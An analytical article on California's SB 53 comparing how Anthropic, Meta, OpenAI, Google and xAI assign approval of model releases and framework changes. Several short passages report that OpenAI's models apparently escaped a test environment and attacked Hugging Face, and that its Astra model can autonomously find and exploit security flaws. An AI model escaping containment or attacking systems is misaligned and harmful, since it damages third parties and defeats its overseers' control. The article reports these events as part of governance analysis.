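# Who signs off on the frontier AI frameworks required by California's SB 53

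## What SB 53 requires, and what it leaves companies to decide

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish a document describing how they manage catastrophic risk from their most advanced models, to follow it, and to issue a report with each new frontier model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

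Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Google and xAI have all published documents of this kind. Inside each company, somebody has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, whether the document may change, and whether the company has followed it. SB 53 specifies in some detail what the documents must cover, but it contains almost nothing about who should make these decisions.

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required annual third-party audits and a full shutdown capability for covered models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 is its narrower successor, and legislators narrowed it further through amendments. These removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis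 for a September hearing. The same analysis says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

### Who must publish what, and when

The law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Only large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework. These are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

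"Catastrophic risk" has a specific meaning here. The statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
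- the model carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that covers ten subjects. Four are technical: the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations for that risk, the security of unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), and the risks of using models inside the company. Another four are outside standards, third-party assessors, safety incidents and updates to the framework itself. The remaining two, release decisions and internal governance, are directly relevant to sign-off.

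SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, but it sets no minimum threshold and no list of tests. A company that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law, so whatever it writes becomes binding. This gives companies an incentive to be vague, because "leadership reviews the evidence" gives the state much less to enforce than "our chief scientist must approve each release in writing."

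Developers must publish the transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework. A company can put all this in a longer document such as a system card, the technical report that commonly accompanies a new model. The law does not require the report to give the name or position of whoever approved the release.

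Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material modification, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change, so a new rule can be in force for almost a month before the public learns of it. The statute does not define "material". It also leaves companies to explain in their frameworks how they determine when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

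### The two provisions on decisions and governance

Section 22757.12(a)(4) requires the framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments, and the adequacy of its mitigations, "as part of the decision to deploy" a frontier model or to use it extensively internally. The wording implies that someone makes a decision and that a review informs it. The company decides whether the reviewer and the decision-maker are different people, whether the reviewer can block a release, and whether anyone keeps a record. Covering internal use is important because a company may run a powerful model on its own research for months before any customer sees it, but the statute does not define "extensively".

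Section 22757.12(a)(9) requires the framework to describe how the company approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A named risk officer with a veto would satisfy that wording, but on its face so would a paragraph about cross-functional teams.

SB 53 does not require a company to name a responsible officer. Nobody has to sign the framework or the transparency report, or attest personally that the company complies. The same is true of the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

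The law mentions officers and directors once, in its whistleblower provisions. At least every quarter, a large developer must share with them the concerns that safety staff have raised through its anonymous internal channel, along with the company's responses, except with any officer or director whom the complaint accuses. The provision gives officers and directors no personal duty to act on these concerns. To protect safety staff from retaliation, the law also defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition is the closest the statute comes to identifying people by their safety function.

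### Who is liable

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a safety incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. Only California's Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause refers only to large developers.

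For a company that only just meets the revenue test, the maximum fine per violation is under 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The total might be considerably higher, since the text leaves unclear whether a breach that lasts for months or affects several models counts as one violation or many.

SB 53 gives private parties few ways to sue. The law firm memo Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but the Act's other provisions carry no private right of action. The law also creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). An executive who approved a dangerous release therefore faces no personal penalty under SB 53. Other laws might still hold that executive liable, because the Act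 leaves existing duties and remedies intact.

SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they implement and comply with their frameworks. Both prohibitions exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption probably gives companies a practical reason to keep good internal records of sign-off, though the law does not require them. A company that can show who checked a claim, and against what evidence, will find it easier to argue that the claim was reasonable.

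### Three acts of sign-off

People who ask who "signs off" on a frontier AI framework may have any of three acts in mind.

Approving a release, the subject of section (a)(4), means deciding to deploy a model to the public or use it extensively inside the company. Whoever approves a release accepts the residual risk, which is what remains after safeguards.

Approving changes to the framework means deciding what the company's rules will be. SB 53's yearly review requirement and 30-day publication rule cover these changes, but neither specifies who inside the company must approve them.

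Answering for compliance means being responsible, after the fact, for whether the company followed its framework. Legally, the company as a whole is responsible. Internally, that responsibility may fall to a compliance officer, a legal department, a board committee or nobody in particular.

These acts need separating because power over one can undo a check on another. Suppose a safety officer can block any release that crosses a risk threshold, but the chief executive can raise the threshold. The strength of the officer's veto then depends on how hard it is to change the framework. SB 53 allows this arrangement if the company publishes the change and a justification on time.

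There is a reasonable case for leaving such matters open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes an approach in which companies design their own risk practices, because they hold much of the relevant expertise, and government bodies verify their claims. The report treats the level of detail in the frameworks as a design choice still open to California. The argument from expertise is strong for capability thresholds and test methods, where the science is unsettled, but it seems weaker for who decides, because a company does not need better evaluations to name the person who approves a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the frameworks of all five companies considered here "sometimes lack" clear decision authority, among other things.

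The European Union offers a more demanding yardstick. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, and Measure 8.1 of the safety and security chapter lists the roles that a company should assign:

- **Ownership:** managing the risks from the company's models.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping the risk owners and tracking how well the process works.
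- **Oversight:** supervising the whole process from above.
- **Assurance:** checking that the process is adequate and reporting on it to the board or a similar body.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares SB 53 with the Code (METR 2026). Under the Code, a company's framework must describe how it allocates responsibility for risk internally, and the people responsible must have adequate staff, money, computing power and access to information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta has not, so for Meta these requirements serve only as a comparison.

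The four roles do not match the three acts of sign-off exactly. The risk owner, for example, might approve releases or might only prepare the decision for someone else. The list is still a fair test of a governance section, because a reader should be able to tell who manages the risk, who supervises that person, and who checks the work of both. However, companies send their full EU framework to the European AI Office and have to publish a summary only where managing the risk requires it, so a company may have assigned every role in a document that the public never sees.

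### The documents, and what came before them

The five companies published their current documents over about five months:

- **19 December 2025:** Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company announced in Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025).
- **30 December 2025:** xAI's frontier AI framework.
- **7 April 2026:** version 2 of Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework.
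- **17 April 2026:** version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).
- **28 May 2026:** OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

Only the first two date from before the law took effect. The statute gives no grace period for frameworks, so Meta, Google and OpenAI each needed a compliant document from 1 January. It also does not require a company to label a document as its legal framework, so an existing voluntary policy could have met the requirement if it covered the ten subjects.

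At OpenAI, that policy was almost certainly its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of which came out in April 2025, months before the law existed. The best evidence is OpenAI's response when a watchdog group accused it in February 2026 of breaking SB 53. The group treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that the group had misread an ambiguous passage and that the company was confident in its compliance. OpenAI would be unlikely to defend itself by arguing over what the document meant if it thought a different document applied.

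Google's interim framework was probably version 3.0, dated 22 September 2025. The version list on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page shows that this version was current on 1 January and remained so until April. Google had published it a week before Newsom signed the bill, and it may have been a poor fit for section (a)(9). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by the newsletter frontierrisk, lists a governance section among the additions in version 3.1, which suggests that version 3.0 had no dedicated governance section.

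Meta's case is the least certain of the three. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Meta among twelve companies with a published safety policy as of that December. That policy is the natural candidate for Meta's SB 53 framework up to 7 April, but it is unclear whether Meta regarded it as the document the law required.

Anthropic avoided the ambiguity by keeping two separate documents from the start. The Frontier Compliance Framework is its SB 53 framework, and the older Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary safety policy, which Anthropic says may go beyond or otherwise differ from what regulation requires. Of the two, SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow only the Frontier Compliance Framework. A materially misleading public claim about following the voluntary policy could still violate the law, because the ban on false statements covers a developer's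 management of catastrophic risk in general.

Since May, OpenAI has also had both a voluntary framework and a legal one. OpenAI (2026) called the voluntary one, the Preparedness Framework, the "foundation" of its approach and described the new document as applying the relevant parts to specific legal duties. But OpenAI's two frameworks are less separate than Anthropic says its own are, because the legal framework refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary one for further detail on how OpenAI governs deployment.

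## Anthropic and Meta: named posts approve a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for implementing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk make the release decision.

Meta's two posts appear in its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it has to follow under SB 53. But Anthropic's two appear in its voluntary policy, and it is much harder to tell what role, if any, they have in the framework SB 53 requires.

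### Anthropic's legal document and its voluntary one

Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said its Frontier Compliance Framework evolved from practices it had followed for years, and that it would also use the framework for other regulatory requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions to "separate compliance frameworks".

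In its index, the Future of Life Institute compared Anthropic's March 2026 compliance framework with version 3.2 of its voluntary policy and found that only the compliance framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This matters because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks. The institute also reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser. Anthropic can include cyber risk in its assessments under the voluntary policy, but the policy doesn't require it to.

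The Future of Life Institute compared each company's governance text with the relevant law, including SB 53's provisions on release decisions and internal governance, but its comparison doesn't identify who approves a release under Anthropic's compliance framework. On both points, it cited only Anthropic's voluntary policy. The only role it drew from the compliance framework was an "AI Incident Commander", connected with the Security or Safeguards team, who investigates possible safety incidents. The framework may still name an approver, since the Institute may have preferred to cite the fuller text. The voluntary policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving releases, but this doesn't establish that the officer has a legal duty to do so.

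Changes to Anthropic's compliance framework are also difficult to follow. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI developers revise their safety frameworks, found that the framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The three earlier texts are no longer on the portal that hosts the document, so readers cannot check Anthropic's account of what it changed. If Anthropic had named an approver in December and removed the reference in July, an outsider would depend on the changelog to find out.

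The public can check changes to Anthropic's voluntary policy much more easily than changes to the framework the law requires. Zhu collected nine versions of the policy, and Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for five of the revisions. Zhu traced all 61 commitments from version 3.0 to version 3.1 and found five material changes, all of which appear in the marked-up text.

### How the voluntary policy handles approval

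The Responsible Scaling Policy organises approval around Risk Reports. In these, Anthropic describes its models' dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, estimates the residual risk, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic sets out this procedure in version 3.4:

1. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff comment on the draft, looking in particular for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
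3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with the comments. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and they make the "ultimate determination" on any deployment or development plans that follow from it.
4. They promptly share their decision, the report and the internal comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors.

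Ordinarily, the board and the Trust learn of an approval after it has been made. The Future of Life Institute thought it unclear whether they could veto one. The wording of the policy suggests they can't, because the chief executive and the officer make the final determination. The board could presumably still step in under its general authority over the company, but the policy doesn't give it that power. The internal comments are still a useful safeguard because they let directors see the objections that the two approvers received.

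Anthropic does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. The natural reading is that both must approve, which would give the officer a veto. The strength of that veto depends on the officer's independence, but the officer is just "a designated member of staff", and the policy has no rule on who appoints or removes them. Because the policy identifies the officer by title only, responsibility passes automatically to a successor, but readers need another source to learn who held the post at the time of a particular release.

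Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each model. Each report covers the models that are already public on a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. A model can therefore reach customers before anyone has approved a Risk Report that covers it.

Anthropic partly closes this gap by committing to publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. However, the four-step procedure applies to Risk Reports, and the policy has no equivalent for these analyses. The policy does generally require the officer to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions" based on the company's risk assessments. A release between reports therefore seems to need the officer's approval if the decision counts as "relevant", but the chief executive's role is less clear.

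If Anthropic starts using a covered model internally between reports, the policy requires it to explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Anthropic doesn't have to name the people who made the decision.

What the approvers have to decide also changed in 2026. Until February, the policy implied that Anthropic would pause development or deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that Version 3.0 removed this language. The chief executive and the officer now must weigh the remaining risk against the benefits, which leaves more to their judgement. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the index recommends that Anthropic reverse it.

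Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They point out that the old commitment was always conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. They would also rather have a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow. I think both views are compatible with the conclusion that who the approvers are and who can overrule them matter more when the rules decide less in advance.

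### When the board and the Trust must approve

In addition to the two executives' approval, Anthropic requires the board and the Trust to explicitly approve a Risk Report when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to move forward. Marginal risk analysis means arguing that Anthropic's models add relatively little risk, given the risks that other companies' models already pose.

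Suppose Anthropic concludes that a new model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, but a competitor already sells a model with the same ability and weaker safeguards. Anthropic might argue that releasing its own model would make little difference. If the decision to release depends on that argument, both bodies have to agree.

Singling out this argument makes sense because any company in a race can make it. Williams and Freund note that relying on the old policy's footnote would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its marginal contribution to risk was small even when it wasn't. Directors and trustees face less day-to-day pressure to ship a model, so they are probably better placed to notice when executives are understating the company's contribution to risk.

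The main weakness is the trigger, because Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the comparison played a "major role". The chief executive and the officer see the finished report first, and they could describe the comparison as secondary and approve the report themselves. This would be hard to hide completely, because when Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk is high and relies even partly on a comparison with competitors, the report must set out how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs. The board and the Trust receive every approved report, so they could see the comparison and dispute how much weight it carried.

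The two bodies approve a report, which may cover models that customers are already using. The policy doesn't require them to approve the report before a model's release.

Williams and Freund suggest a simpler rule, requiring the board to sign off before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level. They think this would cost relatively little and make the company meaningfully more accountable. It seems to me a clear improvement, because the rule would depend on what the model can do instead of how executives describe their reasoning. Somebody would still have to judge whether a model had exceeded that level.

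Version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026, also lets the Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, and it formalises a requirement to brief the Trust regularly (Anthropic, 2026). These powers help the Trust question an approval but don't let it block one.

### Changes to the policy, and complaints about the officer

The chief executive and the officer can propose changes to the voluntary policy, but the board must approve them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of that policy on or before the day it takes effect. For the compliance framework, it has promised a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, which Zhu notes is almost the wording of SB 53.

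The board's role matters because Anthropic changes the policy often, with five versions issued between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the revisions affected checks on the approvers. Before July, Anthropic was to give the unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises the full text to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest. It said that some information is both important to the risk assessment and highly sensitive, especially as the company grows.

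The July revision also narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed if the overall pace of AI progress held steady, even if that pace were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. An external review is mandatory when a Risk Report covers a model above this threshold and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. The change can therefore determine whether outsiders examine the two executives' decision.

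The Responsible Scaling Officer has a part in all three acts of sign-off: approving deployment decisions, proposing changes to the policy, and overseeing its implementation. The officer also interprets the policy in unclear cases and receives reports that the company has broken it. This makes it easy to know whom to ask, but the officer could be judging complaints about their own decisions. The EU Code of Practice, by contrast, lists ownership of risk, oversight and assurance as separate roles.

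Anthropic deals with this problem through its complaints procedure. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously to a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

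In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated reporting policy, which added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The procedure guarantees that complaints about the officer go to the board, but it still has no such guarantee for complaints about the chief executive, who shares the final decision.

### Meta's two approvers

Meta's approval path is shorter and applies to individual models instead of periodic reports. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of version 2 of Meta's framework, the relevant research or product teams first review the assessment of residual risk, joined as needed by a multidisciplinary group of reviewers. Then "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk" can ask for more testing or information, require further mitigations, or approve the model for deployment.

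The summary seems inconsistent about who approves a release. One passage seems to let either the Director or the Chief AI Officer approve a model. Another makes the Director responsible for carrying out the risk process and the related deployments, but requires that a deployment follow consultation with relevant teams and go ahead "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer". Under that passage, the Director's approval alone does not seem to be enough.

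Read literally, the passages conflict if the Director's approval is enough on its own. There are two fairly natural ways to reconcile them. The Director might approve the outcome of the risk review before the Chief AI Officer gives final permission to deploy. Or the Chief AI Officer might delegate the whole decision, so that the Director's approval counts as the Chief AI Officer's own.

I lean towards the reading that the Chief AI Officer always gives final permission, because Meta requires that officer's approval specifically for deployment and the Director works under that officer's supervision. But the summary mixes Meta's words with paraphrase, and small differences in wording could matter.

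The ambiguity could have legal consequences, since Meta must comply with its own framework. A release that only the Director approved would breach the framework if the Chief AI Officer has to give final permission, but not if the officer can delegate that decision. Meta could avoid the problem by having the Chief AI Officer approve every release or by making a one-sentence amendment to the framework.

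Neither reading makes the Director an independent check. The Chief AI Officer oversees the design and operation of the evaluation process, supervises the Director, and must ensure the Director has enough staff, money and computing power. If the Chief AI Officer also leads the development of Meta's models, as the title suggests, the person with the strongest reason to want a release also has the most control over the assessment of its risks. Anthropic's chief executive has a similar conflict of interest, but the company's policy at least appears to require a second person's agreement.

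Meta's board has a more distant role than Anthropic's. It oversees the company's product and regulatory compliance, but the Future of Life Institute found that the framework does not specify any board power over development or deployment decisions. One of the reviewers for the institute's index criticised this omission. The directors may well be able to stop a release under their general authority, but Meta's framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's marginal-risk rule, which requires board approval.

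The Director is also responsible for updating the framework, under the Chief AI Officer's supervision. The Future of Life Institute's summary mentions no role for the board in approving updates. If the summary is complete, the two people who approve releases can also rewrite the rules for approving them, subject to SB 53's publication requirements. A separate internal governance function periodically reviews risk management and oversees product teams' compliance. But the index found no internal or external audit function in the framework, and recommended that Meta establish auditing mechanisms.

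Outsiders also can't easily judge whether an approval was correct. Meta uses benchmark scores to help classify a model's cyber risk, but the Future of Life Institute found no disclosed performance thresholds for chemical and biological risk, so the public has no fixed standard to compare those decisions with.

Meta promises to publish a preparedness report with each frontier release, including its reasons for accepting the residual risk in each area. The index does not list the approver's identity among the report's contents. Including it would help, because the framework can be read as allowing either of two people to approve a release.

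Meta's complaint process is weaker than Anthropic's. Employees can report violations of the framework confidentially or anonymously, and Meta promises to protect those who report in good faith from retaliation. But the reports go to the two approvers, the Chief AI Officer and the Director, as well as to the internal governance function. An employee who thinks an approver ignored evidence would be complaining to that same approver. SB 53 partly remedies this by requiring Meta to leave an accused officer out of the quarterly briefing on safety staff's concerns.

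Meta is developing further protocols for reporting non-compliance. The Future of Life Institute considered the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Anthropic commits not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

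## OpenAI, Google and xAI: leadership, committees and unnamed functions decide

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a release. OpenAI sets out this rule in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, and its SB 53 framework only refers to that document. Google requires approval from an "appropriate governance function" that it doesn't identify. xAI describes the conditions a model must meet before release but doesn't assign anyone to approve the release.

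### OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework names a company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, rather than a person as "responsible for compliance" with SB 53 for covered models in the United States. This may help the Attorney General work out whom to sue. But SB 53 already makes the developer liable, so naming the company adds little information about who is responsible inside it.

OpenAI assigns oversight of risk under the EU Code of Practice to the directors of a separate company, OpenAI Ireland Limited, but gives no board or officer the equivalent task for SB 53. It promises "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" without specifying who conducts them or who sees the results. The framework mentions OpenAI's Chief Compliance Officer and General Counsel only as people who may propose changes to it.

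The framework also doesn't specify who approves a model for release. If the residual risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved" for internal use and may then go to customers. OpenAI documents why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group and from external experts, "as available and appropriate". If that qualifier covers the group as well as the experts, OpenAI could release a model without the group's advice and still comply with the framework.

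OpenAI's SB 53 framework refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for "additional detail" on deployment. It is unclear whether this reference makes the appendix legally binding. If it does, OpenAI would break SB 53 by releasing a model without the approval the appendix requires. If the appendix isn't binding, OpenAI's binding document identifies no approver.

The words "additional detail" suggest background reading, and Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. But OpenAI says the two frameworks together describe its practices. The first reading seems somewhat more likely to fail in court, because a company that wanted to be bound by the appendix could easily have said it would follow it.

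OpenAI lists more people for changes to the legal framework. The Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel and executive leadership may propose updates. The legal function runs the process and decides which updates are needed. Material updates then go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the Irish company's board "for oversight".

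OpenAI titles this passage "Update and approval process" but doesn't assign approval to anyone. The phrase "for oversight" suggests that directors can question a change, but not that they must approve it. OpenAI also doesn't commit to showing them an update before it takes effect. In practice, the legal function probably has the most influence over what the framework requires. Lawyers are better placed to judge whether a change satisfies the statute than whether it makes a dangerous release more likely.

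The legal function also chooses the factors for the framework's yearly assessment. OpenAI promises to write and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it hasn't adhered to the EU Code, but it makes no such promise for SB 53.

### How OpenAI approves a release

The Preparedness Framework is much clearer. OpenAI sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, such as the risk of a biological attack, and a model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. The approval procedure works as follows:

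1. Staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.
2. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper research.
3. If the model needs safeguards, staff describe them in a Safeguards Report, along with the residual risk. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
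4. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the "go/no-go" decision and accepts any residual risk.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it "where necessary".

The group can't block a release. OpenAI says leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group has no power to "filibuster". This rule is sensible because a committee that could delay a decision indefinitely might also delay an urgent fix, and a single final decision-maker is easier to hold responsible.

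The group depends on the person it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. A member who repeatedly advises against releases that the chief executive wants could lose the seat when the term ends.

The group does make one final decision itself, which is whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model when that is ambiguous. This could be important for an update to an existing model or a system that OpenAI uses only internally, because the company could skip the whole procedure if the group decided that the framework didn't apply.

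OpenAI places no limits on whom the chief executive may designate, so the designee could be a safety executive or the head of the product that depends on the model's release. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, but not the designee's name or the group's recommendation. Employees can request a summary of the recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive information, which gives them a way to find out whether leadership overruled the group.

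OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, which is a stronger formal power than Anthropic's policy gives its board in ordinary cases. But Anthropic's directors promptly receive every approved Risk Report, while OpenAI's committee gets "visibility into processes" and can require further information. The committee may not know to ask about a troubling release unless someone brings it to its attention. Neither company requires its board to approve ordinary releases in advance.

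It is also harder now to tell which board Appendix B refers to. The appendix, which OpenAI wrote in April 2025, describes the committee as part of "the OpenAI Board of Directors". The legal framework now places the committee under the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site with machine-checked entries, distinguishes the Foundation from OpenAI Group PBC, the company's business arm, and lists Zico Kolter as the committee's chair as of October 2025. The Foundation's board probably holds the power to reverse a release, but OpenAI could remove the doubt by updating the appendix.

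The chief executive's authority also covers changes to the Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, and its recommendation goes through the same process as a release. Leadership therefore makes the final decision on both, unless the board intervenes. At Anthropic, by contrast, the board must approve changes to the voluntary policy.

If a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are fairly demanding, but unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't require its board to approve a decision that depends on a comparison with a competitor.

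### What changed at OpenAI in the second half of 2026

The procedure faced a serious test with a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It also cited an incident in which, according to press reports, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

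On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By 26 October, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed an addendum to the system card for GPT-6 Astra. Under Appendix B, the person who accepted the residual risk for that release should have been the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated.

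In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra had neared that level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the document dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI was still applying the framework's Critical threshold to Astra.

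On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper's ideal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that the aviation and nuclear industries use.

OpenAI's guidelines for training safety would give safety staff more power over training than Appendix B gives them over release. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a review by several senior managers, including the research lead or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each reviewer should be able to veto a training run. The managers in charge of a run should also be accountable, including in their performance reviews, for its safety case and for any response to an incident. OpenAI had begun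 applying the recommendations but expected to revise them.

A head of safety with this veto could stop a dangerous model from being trained further but, under Appendix B, couldn't veto its release once training was over. It's hard to see why OpenAI would want an individual veto at one stage but not the other. Both decisions involve benefits that a safety executive may not be best placed to weigh, whether the commercial and public benefits of a release or the benefits of a training run, so that doesn't seem to explain the difference.

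OpenAI described its wider approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These reviews give the company more chances to catch a problem, but the chief executive could still make the final decision. Appendix B remains the clearest public rule on who decides, although the rewrite could replace it.

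*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter post from July, reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's Head of Safety Systems, would leave at the end of the month. It also reported that OpenAI had merged safety and research under Mia Glaese, who reports to Mark Chen, the Chief Research Officer. If so, safety staff report through Glaese to an executive whose main job is to advance the company's research, which weakens their independence before any recommendation reaches Altman.

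In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) included the company's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety". The statement didn't mention a Head of Preparedness, one of the posts OpenAI had listed in its legal framework less than three months earlier.

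A vacant Head of Preparedness post wouldn't breach OpenAI's framework, which lists the holder only as someone who may propose changes. The dispute matters more for the quality of the evidence, because under the arrangement the Financial Times described, different specialists assess different risks, and the Safety Advisory Group may be the first body to consider the risks together.

### Google's "appropriate governance function"

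Google's framework is clear about when a release needs approval but gives almost no detail about who approves it. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for severe risks and lower "tracked capability levels" for significant ones. If a model reaches one of these levels, Google can release it only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. For a critical level, that function must also consider a safety case.

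The governance section of Google's framework is three sentences long. Google describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and its responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". The section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating concerns, but it doesn't identify any committee, post or person. A reader can't tell whether the function that approves a release is a board committee, a group of researchers or one vice president.

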